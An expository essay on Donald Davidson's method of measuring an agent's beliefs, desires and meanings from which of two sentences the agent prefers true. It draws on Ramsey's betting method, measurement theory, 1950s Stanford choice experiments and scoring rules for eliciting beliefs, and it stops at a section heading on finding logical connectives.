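# Measuring an Agent's Beliefs from Which Sentences It Prefers to Be True

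## Why beliefs have to be inferred from choices

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely someone thinks something is. A person who is sure it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 1 in rain, a person who is sure it won't has a credence of 0, and most people are usually somewhere in between. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so a standard way to measure one in philosophy and economics is to infer it from the person's choices.

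In essays from 1980 onwards, several of which appear in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an observer who knew nothing of an agent's language could still work out the agent's degrees of belief, its desires and the meanings of its words. The only evidence needed would be which of two sentences the agent would rather have true. Davidson called this attitude preferring one sentence true rather than another, or "preferring true" for short. His proposal combines a method for measuring belief that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised in 1926 with the American philosopher W. V. Quine's account of how a linguist might translate a wholly unknown language.

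### Two unknowns behind one choice

In *Expressing Evaluations* (1984), Davidson imagines wanting to see into the next valley and having two mountains to choose between. K1 is the easier climb, but the valley might not be visible from its summit. K2 is harder, but the view from it is certain. The best outcome is to climb K1 and see the valley, the worst is to climb K1 and not see it, and climbing K2 is in between.

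Suppose K1 with the view is worth 1 to the climber, K1 without the view is worth 0, and K2 is worth 0.5. If the climber thinks the chance of a view from K1 is p, then setting off up K1 is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and the climber will choose K1 when p is above 0.5. So an observer who knows the three values and sees the climber start up K1 can infer that the climber thinks a view is more likely than not. If the observer instead knows that p is 0.6 but doesn't know the value of K2, the same choice shows that K2 is worth less than 0.6 to the climber.

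An observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its values learns very little from its choice. A confident climber (p = 0.9) who hardly minds a hard ascent (K2 worth 0.8) climbs K1, and so does a pessimist (p = 0.3) who dreads K2 (worth 0.2). In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson describes a simple preference, which is liking one thing more than another with no measure of how much more, as "the resultant of two unknowns".

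Ramsey would not have measured beliefs by asking people how sure they feel, because he did not think that feelings of conviction were what mattered. The philosopher Edward Elliott quotes him as saying that the degree of a belief is, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott (2017) takes Ramsey to mean that a degree of belief is whatever plays a certain part, alongside desire, in producing behaviour. This ties belief to choice but does not solve the problem of the two unknowns.

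### Ramsey's way out

Ramsey's method appears in "Truth and Probability", a paper that came out only after his death in 1930. It starts from an assumption about how people choose. A gamble is an option that gives one result if some event happens and another if it does not. Ramsey assumed that people value a gamble at the average of its results, weighting each result by how likely they think it. For the gamble "A if s, B if not", where p is the subject's degree of belief in s, that means:

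value of the gamble = p × (value of A) + (1 − p) × (value of B)

The observer begins by looking for an event that the subject thinks exactly as likely as not. Take two prizes, A and B, of which the subject prefers A, and some event e, say the fall of a coin. Offer a choice between "A if e, B if not" and "B if e, A if not". A subject who thought e more likely than not would want the better prize to go with e. A subject who thought e less likely than not would want the better prize to go with e's failing to happen. If the subject does not care which gamble it is, then

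p × A + (1 − p) × B = p × B + (1 − p) × A

and since A and B differ in value, the only solution is p = 0.5. The observer has not needed to know how much better A is than B, only that it is better. That is the trick: one belief comes out before anyone has measured the strength of any desire.

With e in hand, the observer can measure desires. Give A the value 1 and B the value 0. Now search for an outcome C such that the subject is indifferent between having C for certain and having "A if e, B if not". The gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, so C is worth 0.5, halfway between A and B. Repeating the search between A and C turns up an outcome D worth 0.75; repeating it between C and B turns up one worth 0.25. Each round halves the gaps, and ten rounds give a scale with steps of less than a thousandth. (Ramsey himself defined equal gaps in value and not midpoints, but the reasoning is the same.)

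The scale of desires then serves to measure every other belief. Let s be any sentence at all, perhaps "the train will be late". Suppose the subject is indifferent between D for certain, which is worth 0.75, and the gamble "A if s, B if not". The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or simply p. So p = 0.75, and that is the subject's degree of belief that the train will be late. For prizes with other values the rule is:

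degree of belief in s = (value of the sure thing − value of B) ÷ (value of A − value of B)

Money bets would be a quicker way to measure beliefs if value rose in proportion to money, but for most people a second thousand pounds matters less than the first. Someone who turns down a bet may doubt that the event will happen, or may only dislike the prospect of losing. Ramsey's midpoints avoid this problem because they measure what the prizes are worth to the subject.

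The method can fail if the subject cares about the event e, here the coin toss, in itself, or if e changes what the prizes are worth. In a rough example from Elliott, one prize is a puppy, the other is a kitten, and the condition of the gamble is that puppies spread disease while kittens do not. If that condition holds, the puppy is a worse prize, and the sum above no longer works. Ramsey therefore required at least one "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the subject whatever else is the case. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that hardly anything qualifies, since even whether Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head matters to a person who has bet money on it. Elliott finds this unconvincing, because Ramsey meant to compare situations that are alike in every other respect, including payouts. He takes more seriously the complaint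 that Ramsey's definition makes sense only if the world divides into elementary facts that are independent of one another, a doctrine few philosophers now hold, and he proves new versions of Ramsey's result that do not require ethical neutrality. The difficulty affects only the early steps. When the observer later measures how strongly the subject believes the train will be late, the prizes can already include whether the train is late, so it does no harm if the subject cares about it.

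Another worry concerns the experiment rather than the algebra. Ramsey imagined an experimenter who had "the power of the Almighty", and had persuaded the subject of it, so that he could offer the subject a choice between whole courses of events. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher whose own theory is discussed below, pointed out that persuading the subject of this would greatly change the beliefs the experimenter wanted to measure. The philosopher Richard Bradley suggests asking subjects to choose as if the options were really open to them. Elliott says this reduces the disturbance to their beliefs to the extent that people can do it.

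Ramsey knew that people don't always judge gambles by their expected value. He compared this assumption to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although physicists know it to be wrong, and thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate decisions. Three years later, in the 1929 postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up the psychological reading of his theory and treated the laws of probability as a condition of consistency on agents who act to maximize expected value. Davidson drew on both views. He agreed that the theory sets a standard of rationality, and added that a creature whose preferences fell far short of that standard would have no beliefs or desires to measure.

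### What it is to measure something

Measuring a desire is more like measuring a length with a ruler than it may seem, and Davidson often relied on the comparison.

*Theory of Measurement* (Luce and Suppes, 1974) gives the example of measuring a wooden stud for a house by laying copies of it end to end and counting how many foot rules match their combined length. If ten studs are between 83 and 84 foot rules long, each stud is between 8.3 and 8.4 feet long, and using a hundred studs would narrow the range further. Numbers can represent lengths because the relations among numbers match those among sticks. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third, and the same is true of "greater than" among numbers. Joining sticks end to end corresponds to adding. The numbers record relations that hold among the sticks anyway, and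 Davidson remarks in *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?* (1995) that a stick doesn't need a number to have its length.

Some relations among numbers don't correspond to anything in the things they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer twice the second. Equal gaps stay equal, though. For example, 30, 45 and 60 degrees Celsius become 86, 113 and 140 degrees Fahrenheit. An interval scale is one on which only comparisons between gaps are meaningful. Length is on a ratio scale, which has a non-arbitrary zero, so an object that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

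Ramsey measured desires on an interval scale. Setting B at 0 and A at 1 was a free choice, like setting the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. If the observer had set B at 20 and A at 100, outcome D would be at 80, and the degree of belief in the late train would still be (80 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 0.75. A ratio of two gaps does not depend on the unit or the zero, so Ramsey could derive definite degrees of belief from a partly arbitrary scale of desire.

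Ramsey's search for prizes midway in value between two others has a precedent in the psychology of hearing that Davidson found surprising. When people tune a note to sound midway between two others, different listeners settle on roughly the same pitch. Their judgements are also consistent enough to form an interval scale, although no one has measured a string or counted vibrations.

A procedure like this works only if the subject's preferences meet certain conditions. A representation theorem is a proof that if they do, there are numbers (here, degrees of belief and values) that reproduce all the preferences. A uniqueness theorem proves how much of the numerical scale is arbitrary, which is only the unit for length, but both the unit and the zero for temperature or desire. Ramsey listed eight conditions and stated the result without proving it. Some are modest, for example that someone indifferent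 between x and y, and between y and z, is indifferent between x and z. Others are demanding, for example that for any two outcomes there is a third exactly halfway between them in value, which can hold only if the subject has preferences over infinitely many outcomes.

A theorem of this sort does not show whether any actual person meets its conditions. In *What Thought Requires* (2001), Davidson concedes that experiments seldom find perfect agreement with the theory, but adds that they do not find many absurd departures from it either. He notes that the theory of length has the same problem. It would be false if "longer than" failed to be transitive in a single case, yet people keep using rulers even when their readings are slightly inconsistent.

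### The third unknown

Ramsey's experimenter has to describe the options, usually in words. Suppose the offer is "a holiday if tomorrow is dry, nothing if it is not", and the method yields a degree of belief of 0.75. The experimenter concludes that the subject is fairly confident of a day without rain. But this subject counts a day with one passing shower as dry. The 0.75 is the subject's degree of belief in "tomorrow is dry" in that looser sense, and the experimenter is wrong to apply it to a day without rain. Further choices may never expose the mistake, because the subject will keep using "dry" in the same way.

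Davidson, who had run experiments on choice in the 1950s, argued in 1980 that this is the normal situation. The people in such experiments are in effect choosing between sentences, and the experimenter assumes that the sentences mean the same to them as to the experimenter. Davidson wrote that experimental results had repeatedly thrown doubt on this assumption. By 1984 he was calling it the fatal drawback of decision theory for his purposes, because he wanted to explain how one person comes to understand another, and the theory presupposed much of that understanding.

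A sentence is a string of words in some language, and a proposition is what someone uses a sentence to say or think. An English speaker who says "It is raining" and a French speaker on the same street who says "Il pleut" can express the same proposition. Two people who use the sentence "tomorrow is dry" in different senses express different propositions. Beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily report them, have propositions as their contents, but an observer can hear or see only sentences.

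Quine had started from the sentences a speaker assents to, and Davidson's earlier work used a close relative of assent, holding true, which is the yes-or-no attitude of accepting a sentence as true. But whether a man holds "the river is deep" true depends on both what he takes the words to mean and what he believes about the river. If an observer misreads the words, a compensating error about the man's beliefs will still explain why he holds the sentence true. The observer therefore cannot use holding true to find out the meanings first and measure the beliefs afterwards.

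Davidson also came to think that yes-or-no evidence was too coarse. Much of a word's meaning shows in what a speaker counts as evidence for applying it. If one sentence means that there is a patter on the roof and another means that it is raining, then confidence in the first ought to raise confidence in the second. To detect that, an observer needs the speaker's degrees of belief. The way to get those is by Ramsey's kind of method, which requires knowing what the options mean, so neither meanings nor degrees of belief can be worked out first.

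His answer was to use the attitude of preferring one sentence true rather than another, which results from all three unknowns together but which an observer can identify without having solved for any of them. Whether a woman would rather have "the river is deep" true than "the bridge is open" depends on what she takes the two sentences to mean, how much she wants the things they describe, and how likely she thinks various circumstances are if one or the other is true. Preferring true also has an advantage over holding true, because preferences show in choices, while holding a sentence true has no direct connection with action.

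Davidson argues that an observer can detect such a preference before understanding the sentences, because it is a relation between an agent and two sentences, and the observer can identify a sentence by its sound or shape. A waiter who cannot read the menu can still record that a guest wants the fourth line and not the sixth. The relation is extensional, which means that it holds however one describes the things it relates. If the guest prefers the fourth line, and the fourth line is the one in red ink, then the guest prefers the one in red ink. Ordinary reports of belief are not extensional. Someone may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both are Venus, so an observer who reports a belief has to get its content right from the start.

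Preferring a sentence to be true is a psychological attitude, not a piece of behaviour, and Davidson did not claim otherwise. The agent must understand the sentences, but the observer, who does not, can identify the preference without having to say what it is about.

Moving from propositions to sentences meant giving up Ramsey's gambles. To treat a sentence as a gamble, an agent has to see a connection, usually a causal one, between an event and a prize, such as winning a horse because a coin lands heads. Davidson saw no way for an observer to tell that an agent had grasped such a connection without already being able to talk to the agent. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, a study of how Davidson's proposal changed over the years, argues that the subject understands a gamble as a proposition of the form "A if C, B if not C", and the observer does not yet have propositions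 to work with. Davidson therefore turned to a theory that Jeffrey had published in 1965, which has no special class of gambles. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition has both a probability and a desirability, and a rule that Davidson calls the desirability axiom connects the two by averaging. Davidson kept this structure but replaced Jeffrey's propositions with uninterpreted sentences.

### The procedure in outline

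The whole procedure then runs as follows.

1. Record, for many pairs of the agent's sentences, which of the two the agent would rather have true.
2. From the pattern of these preferences, find the agent's words for "not", "and" and "or".
3. With those words identified, calculate how likely the agent takes each sentence to be, and how much the agent wants it to be true.
4. Watch how the degrees of belief change with events that observer and agent can both perceive. A sentence that becomes nearly certain whenever it rains probably means that it is raining.
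5. Work out the more theoretical words from what the agent treats as evidence for what.
6. Put the agent's beliefs and desires into the observer's own words.

From the fourth step on, the observer also has to assume that the agent is largely consistent and largely right about the world. Davidson, following Quine, called this the principle of charity. Without it, a sentence that the agent accepts only when it rains could just as well mean that the sun is shining, because the agent might always be wrong about the weather.

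Davidson meant this outline as an informal proof that the evidence would be enough, and as a way of showing how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another. For those purposes, it does not matter if no one ever carries it out. He was not describing how children learn to talk or how linguists work in the field. Actual interpreters never have so many recorded preferences, and they always have a great deal of other evidence, such as what people tend to want. But anyone who wants to use the outline as a method of measurement has a practical problem at the first step. As Rabinowicz observes, Davidson does not discuss how an observer should test which of two sentences the agent prefers true.

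## Recording which of two sentences an agent prefers true

In *What Thought Requires*, Davidson says that anyone testing his theory would have to "devise a way of telling" when an agent prefers one sentence true rather than another. This would be a recording operation, which consists of something the observer does and a rule for reading the outcome as a preference. The equivalent for length is laying two sticks side by side and seeing which one extends past the other.

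Suppose the sentences are again "the river is deep" and "the bridge is open". An observer might ask a woman which she would rather were true, offer to make one of them true, announce one as news and watch her reaction, or find out what she would pay for one to be true. These methods can give different answers even when she is perfectly consistent, because they measure different things.

### Four possible operations

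People who share a language can simply ask each other which sentence they would rather have true, but Davidson's observer doesn't yet know the agent's language, including its words for "would you rather". Even in a shared language, the question is ambiguous. The woman might answer based on what she would bring about if she could, what she hopes to discover, or which state of affairs is better for people in general.

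Offering to make the chosen sentence true avoids some of this, because the agent's answer then has consequences. A waiter who cannot read the menu can still bring the dish on the fourth line, since the cook can read it. But an observer who does not understand "the bridge is open", and has no one to help who does, does not know how to make it true. Nobody can make the river deep on request or change whether a sentence about last week is true. The agent also has to understand that choosing a sentence will cause it to be true, and this is the kind of causal connection that led Davidson to give up Ramsey's gambles.

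An observer can test more sentences by announcing news. The observer can tell the woman that the bridge is open, or that it was open last week, and see whether she is pleased. But an announcement works only once, because once she believes it, her beliefs are no longer the ones the observer set out to measure. If the observer announces falsehoods, the woman will soon stop believing the announcements. Letting her choose which of two pieces of news to hear doesn't solve this, because her choice may only show what she is curious about. Someone waiting for medical results may want to open the frightening envelope first. In practice the observer has to ask about hypothetical news, as in "suppose you learned that the bridge was open", which again requires some shared language.

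Payment seems to offer more than the others, since it gives an amount as well as a direction. If the woman would pay £5 to have the bridge open and £2 to have the river deep, she apparently prefers the first. But Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, that people's payments do not always agree with their choices. A person offered a 90 per cent chance of winning £4 or a 30 per cent chance of winning £12 may choose the first, yet name a higher price for the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the bet's other features, so the size of the prize dominates. A straight choice has no such starting point. An observer who records payments for some pairs and choices for others could therefore end up with a circular ranking.

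### Learning that a sentence is true and making it true

The difference between learning that a sentence is true and making it true matters most, because it would remain even if people answered every question carefully. A farmer has cut his hay and wants a dry day tomorrow. On a scale where a tautology has the value 0, a dry day is worth 5 to him and a wet one −5, and he thinks the two equally likely. He has a barometer that he hasn't looked at, and he thinks that if it reads high, the chance of a dry day is 90 per cent. A cake in the larder would be worth 1 to him whatever the weather.

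As news, the two sentences have these values for him:

"the barometer reads high": 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4

"there is a cake in the larder": 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) + 1 = 1

He would much rather learn that the barometer reads high. But suppose someone offers to make one of the sentences true, by pushing the needle round or by putting a cake in the larder. Pushing the needle does nothing to the weather, so a dry day is as likely as before:

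"the barometer reads high": 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0

"there is a cake in the larder": 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) + 1 = 1

Now he takes the cake. His beliefs and desires haven't changed, and he has made no mistake.

Jeffrey's theory, which Davidson adopted, needs the first pair of numbers. The barometer can read high on a dry day or a wet one, and the desirability axiom makes the value of "the barometer reads high" an average over those two cases, weighted by how likely each is given a high reading. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the average is 4. An observer who recorded the farmer's choices by offering to make sentences true, and applied Jeffrey's rule to those choices, would find that a high reading was worth nothing to the farmer. The observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that the farmer sees no connection between barometers and weather.

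Some philosophers, including David Lewis, think that rational choice depends on what an act would bring about rather than on what it would be a sign of, and they have built causal decision theories to reflect this. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, explain why switching to one of these theories, which might let us keep the making-true operation, would make the observer's task harder. The usual causal theories take a framework such as Jeffrey's and add hypotheses about what depends causally on what, so the observer would also have to work out the agent's causal beliefs, which are especially hard to infer from its behaviour.

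This removes part of the original reason for using preferring true. Davidson liked it because preferences show in choices. But choosing is a way of making things true, and the theory needs the value of finding them to be true. The two values agree for a great many sentences, including the one about the cake, because the truth of the sentence is not a sign of anything it does not also cause. An observer who does not yet know what the sentences mean can't tell in advance which ones those are. The safest operation is therefore to present each sentence as something the agent might discover, even though it would be much easier to hand things over and watch.

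### Other attitudes that look the same

A traveller waiting at a port is shown two cards, "the ferry is late" and "the ferry is early", and points to the first. He may want the ferry to be late so that he has time to finish his breakfast, or he may know that it is always late. In a note to their paper, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise this difficulty about Davidson's procedure, which they call "somewhat puzzling". They ask how the interpreter can tell whether someone chooses a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true, then set the question aside. The difficulty is serious for Davidson because, if the observer has actually recorded a ranking by likelihood, any desirabilities calculated from it are meaningless. The two kinds of ranking do differ in structure, since nothing can rank above a tautology in likelihood, though many things can in desirability.

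Factors other than belief can also distort the choice. The traveller might point to the card whose words are more familiar to him, because people at that port say "the ferry is late" every morning. He might choose the more polite sentence, or the card on the right. He might also point to the card he thinks the questioner is hoping for, which he is likely to be thinking about if he has no idea why a stranger is showing him cards. In each case the observer records a choice between two sentences, and can't tell from that choice alone that it doesn't show which sentence the traveller prefers true.

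Davidson had made a similar point about objects. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, quotes a passage in which Davidson imagines a man who takes an apple when offered an apple and a pear. The man may have preferred the apple, or he may have preferred whatever was on his left, was red, or caught his eye first. Repeating the offer helps somewhat, but the experimenter still has to work out what the man would count as the same offer. Davidson took this as a further reason to join the theory of choice to a theory of interpretation.

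Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who had run experiments with Davidson, was unimpressed by the argument. He replied that a physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes, and that researchers have a well-developed theory of experimental design for this. An experimenter who worries that the man likes things on his left can put the apple on his right. Suppes added that if Davidson's argument were sound, nobody could draw definite conclusions about which foods animals prefer, yet there is a large literature in which researchers do so.

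He seems to be right about left and right, because an observer can swap the positions of two cards, change the order in which they appear and have somebody else ask the question, all without understanding the words on them. Once the options are sentences, the observer also needn't decide straight away what the agent was choosing them *as*, because later steps work that out. But rearranging the cards doesn't show whether the agent chose a sentence because it wants it to be true or because it expects it to be true. To separate the two by design, an experimenter would pick sentences that are likely and unwelcome, or unlikely and welcome, and would need to understand them first.

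### The die with nonsense syllables

In the first half of 1954, Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel ran an experiment that shows how much work it takes to record preferences cleanly, even when everyone speaks the same language. They recruited nineteen male students through Stanford's employment service (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes 1955, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*). The students expected to staple papers for a dollar an hour. The experimenters offered each one the chance to gamble with his two dollars in wages instead, and only one person they asked declined. They had privately promised the employment service that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

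The experimenters had more trouble than expected finding the even-chance event that Ramsey's method starts from. In pilot studies they tried a coin, then odd and even numbers on a die, then whether two coins matched, but each time most people preferred to bet one way. Their choices alone don't show whether, for example, they thought heads more likely or just liked winning on heads. The experimenters then had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because earlier research had found that such syllables call almost nothing to mind. They had two more dice made, one with WUH and XEQ and the other with QUG and QUJ. All nineteen students treated these as even bets.

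The way they established this also tests for indifference. The students always had to choose, so none could answer that he didn't mind. Davidson and colleagues also couldn't look for options that a student chose half the time, as the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee had done in an earlier experiment, because a student who had chosen one option over another almost always chose it again. Instead, they added a cent to the winnings of one bet. In one offer, a student could either win 5 cents on ZOJ and lose 5 on ZEJ, or win 6 cents on ZEJ and lose 5 on ZOJ. A student who thinks the syllables equally likely will take the second bet, and will switch to ZOJ when the extra cent is moved there. If he consistently chooses the bet with the extra cent, he can't think either syllable much more likely than the other.

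Experimenters used the same device elsewhere to locate indifference. In one example, a student chooses between a bet that wins 12 cents or loses some amount and a bet that wins 6 cents or loses 11. He takes the first bet when the possible loss is 16 or 17 cents and refuses it when the loss is 18 or 20. The experimenters never see him indifferent, but they can say that his point of indifference lies between a loss of 17 cents and a loss of 18. They read each choice as showing only that he either preferred the option he took or was indifferent. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson treats choices between sentences the same way. His basic relation is that the agent would "weakly prefer" one sentence true, which allows for a tie.

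The observer can't test for a tie between two sentences by adding a small bonus to one of them, though. Adding a penny to "the bridge is open" would mean saying "the bridge is open *and* you get a penny", and the word for "and" is one of the things the procedure is supposed to find. One rough substitute is to allow "neither" as an answer, though the agent may use it to save effort. Another is to treat two sentences as tied until the observer finds a third that the agent ranks between them.

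Once they had an even bet, Davidson and colleagues looked for sums of money that were equally spaced in value for each student, then checked whether the student's further choices fitted that spacing. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed every check. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and the other two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were deciding erratically. For twelve of the fifteen who passed, value was not proportional to money even over a range of a few dozen cents.

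Seven of these students then bet with a die that could land on only four sides, so each side had an objective chance of 0.25. Five gave consistent results, which put their degrees of belief in a given side within fairly narrow ranges, such as 0.19 to 0.21 for one student and 0.17 to 0.18 for another. The midpoints of the five ranges averaged 0.206. Five people are too few to tell much about how humans judge one-in-four chances, and the experimenters gave the figures mainly to illustrate the method. Still, the results show that an observer can get a number for someone's belief without asking how likely he thinks anything is.

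Eight students came back after a few days to several weeks, and three of them reproduced their earlier choices exactly. Across all the repeat sessions, the old and new ranges overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons. Four of the six failures came from one foreign student who had some difficulty with the language, which the experimenters thought might have affected his behaviour. This is only one case, but it is consistent with recorded choices depending on how the subject understands the offers.

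The experimenters also found that choices shifted for reasons unrelated to the value of the prizes. After a syllable came up three times in a row, most students temporarily thought it less likely to come up again. Some thought the same of a syllable that had merely been paired with attractive prizes in several offers. A few wins or losses in a row made students optimistic or gloomy, and they then answered the same offers differently. To counter these effects, the experimenters rotated the three dice and did not throw them until the student had made all his choices. They also told each student that they did not expect any particular behaviour of him and were not testing his intelligence, which should have reduced the temptation to please them.

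Each offer still depended on the student's previous answers, so he could often tell that the experimenter was looking for the point at which he would switch. The experimenter also knew which answer would confirm the theory. Davidson and colleagues thought it would be better to fix the offers in advance and present them in random order. The same advice applies directly when the agent is choosing between sentences.

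### When the same person chooses differently

The students in 1954 were unusually consistent. In general, people do change their answers, and in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak describe five ways a theorist can respond. The first is to treat the theory as a standard and every departure from it as the subject's error. The second is to deny that the options were the same, since winning a dollar now differs slightly from winning a dollar in ten minutes. The third is to count every inconsistency as indifference, but Davidson and Marschak expected that this would make people indifferent to nearly everything. The fourth is to define preference by frequency, as Mosteller and Nogee had done, so that a person prefers what he chooses more than half the time. The fifth, which Davidson and Marschak chose, goes further and builds the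 probability of each choice into the theory itself.

How often a subject chooses one option over another carries information about the strength of the preference. Someone who picks a over b nine times in ten, but c over d only six times in ten, presumably sees a bigger difference between a and b than between c and d. In the theory, the probability of choosing a over b is at least as great as that of choosing c over d exactly when the gap in value between a and b is at least as great as the gap between c and d. This fails when a person always makes the same choice. Everyone always takes 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing, so the two probabilities are equal, but nobody thinks the two gaps are equal. The theory therefore applies only to options close enough in value that the subject sometimes chooses each of them.

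It also relaxes the ordinary requirement of transitivity, that a person who prefers a to b and b to c prefers a to c. Under the weaker of Davidson and Marschak's two versions, a person who chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, will choose a over c at least half the time. The stronger version also requires him to choose a over c at least as often as he makes either of the other two choices.

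Davidson and Marschak tested this without showing anyone the same pair twice. In a pilot study that repeated pairs to count how often people chose each option, they nearly always gave the same answer again, and their remarks suggested that they remembered it. Reversing the order of the bets and putting other offers in between did not help. Seventeen students from an elementary logic class each made 319 choices over three sessions. Of these, 304 formed overlapping sets of three in which a person could choose in a circle, taking a over b, b over c and c over a. Someone choosing at random would do this in a quarter of the sets, or 19 out of 76. The students averaged 7.88 circles (10.4 per cent) in the 76 sets that compared bets with one another and 8.12 (10.7 per cent) in the 76 that compared differences in value. These rates are if anything a little below the 13.75 per cent that the stronger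 version of transitivity predicted on the experimenters' statistical assumptions.

Circles were much more common when the bets were nearly equal. When the average winnings differed by no more than half a cent on all three cards, about 20 per cent of the sets were circular, against about 9 per cent of the rest. So an occasional circle in a ranking of sentences may only mean that the agent prefers them almost equally, not that the agent is irrational or the operation is faulty. An observer should check whether the reversals cluster as they would if the sentences were nearly tied.

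The rate also fell with practice, from 13.4 per cent of sets in the first session to 7.4 per cent in the third, even though no card appeared twice. Davidson and Marschak say that one could describe the students as having learned to be transitive. This slightly complicates any attempt to measure preferences that existed before the questions. The students may have had settled preferences and become better at expressing them, or they may have become consistent partly because they were asked hundreds of questions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. An observer should at least keep early and late answers separate.

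### The neutral point

Even a perfectly steady ranking doesn't show which sentences the agent would welcome and which she would dread. Suppose the woman ranks "the bridge is open" above "the river is deep", and that above "the road is flooded". She might welcome all three, or dread all three and dread the flood most. To find out which, the observer needs to compare them with a sentence that is neither good news nor bad.

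A tautology such as "it rains or it does not" serves this purpose, because someone who learns it learns nothing. Its value is the value of things as they already stand. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it as a fixed point: however one assigns numbers to an agent's preferences in Jeffrey's theory, the tautology gets a desirability of 0 and a probability of 1. (A contradiction gets a probability of 0 and has no desirability at all.)

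The tautology also limits how a rational agent can rank other sentences. Davidson notes that such an agent can't prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or prefer the tautology to both. For the farmer, a dry day is worth 5, a wet day −5, and the tautology 0. If he would be equally glad to learn that tomorrow will be dry or that it will be wet, he is certain to get good news, so he should already be that pleased. This limit will let the observer search for the agent's word for "not".

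Asking someone to compare a real prospect with a tautology is awkward. A woman who is asked "would you rather that the bridge were open, or that it rained or didn't rain?" will look for the point of the question, because people usually assume there is one. It is better to fit the comparison to the method the observer is already using. If the method is giving her news, the observer asks whether she would be glad or sorry to learn that the bridge is open, compared with learning nothing. If it is offering to make a sentence true, she can accept the offer or leave things as they are. If it is payment, she can pay to have the sentence true, pay to have it false, or keep her money.

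"Leave things alone" isn't perfectly neutral either. Mosteller and Nogee had offered people bets that they could accept or refuse. Davidson and colleagues objected that if people like or dislike gambling itself, this design maximizes the distortion, because only one option involves gambling. In their own experiment they mostly compared one gamble with another so that the feeling would cancel out. Where they used a sure outcome, they had to correct for a taste or distaste for gambling in about a third of the students. Similarly, an agent who likes to say yes will rank every sentence above the neutral point. As a precaution, the observer can also ask about a sentence's negation, once they have a candidate for it, since nobody should rank both above the neutral point.

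Sentences other than tautologies can also tie with the neutral point. If the woman is already certain that the sun rose this morning, "the sun rose this morning" will tie with "it rains or it does not", because learning either would tell her nothing new. A tie therefore shows only that a sentence is no news to her or that she is indifferent to what it reports.

### How the description changes the answer

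Jeffrey's theory assumes that an agent gives the same probability and desirability to two sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances, but people often don't. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built their support theory (1994) on the finding that describing an event in more detail tends to raise its judged probability. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" to be more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Listing the causes presumably brings to mind cases that the shorter phrase does not.

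If the farmer is like this, he will be more confident that tomorrow will be "sunny, cloudy or foggy, but without rain" than that it will be "dry". An observer who recorded a choice involving one of these sentences as if it involved the other would mix up two different degrees of belief. Recording sentences word for word, as Davidson's method requires, keeps the evidence separate, but it does not fix the later calculations, which assume that equivalent sentences have equal values. It is sensible to include some rewordings of the same sentence, see how far apart they rank, and not trust any smaller difference between other sentences.

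### Paying people to report their beliefs honestly

Where the subject does share a language with the observer, and understands numbers, there is a tempting short cut: ask for a degree of belief and make honesty pay. Economists have designed schemes for this. In one of them, the binarized scoring rule, a person reports a number r for the chance of some event and then has a chance of winning a fixed prize. That chance is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. For someone whose degree of belief is p, the overall chance of winning is

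p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²]

which is highest when r = p. A person who thinks the train is 75 per cent likely to be late and says so has an 81.25 per cent chance of the prize. Reporting 50 per cent, or 100 per cent, brings that down to 75. Because there is only one prize, and the report affects only the chance of getting it, it shouldn't matter how the person feels about risk or how much a second thousand pounds is worth.

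In theory, this solves Ramsey's problem without any of his machinery. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), the economists David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested whether people respond to the scheme as the algebra implies. Giving people information about the incentives made their reports less truthful, and the errors tended to pull reports towards the middle of the scale. When people chose directly among the scheme's rewards, most did not pick the one that is best in theory. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that moving a report from 75 to 50 per cent lowers the chance of winning by only about six percentage points, so a person who feels safer near the middle loses little by reporting a number there. A scheme that rewards honesty in theory may therefore still record something other than belief if the people using it do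 not see the rewards as its designers do.

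## Finding "not", "and" and "or" in an unknown language

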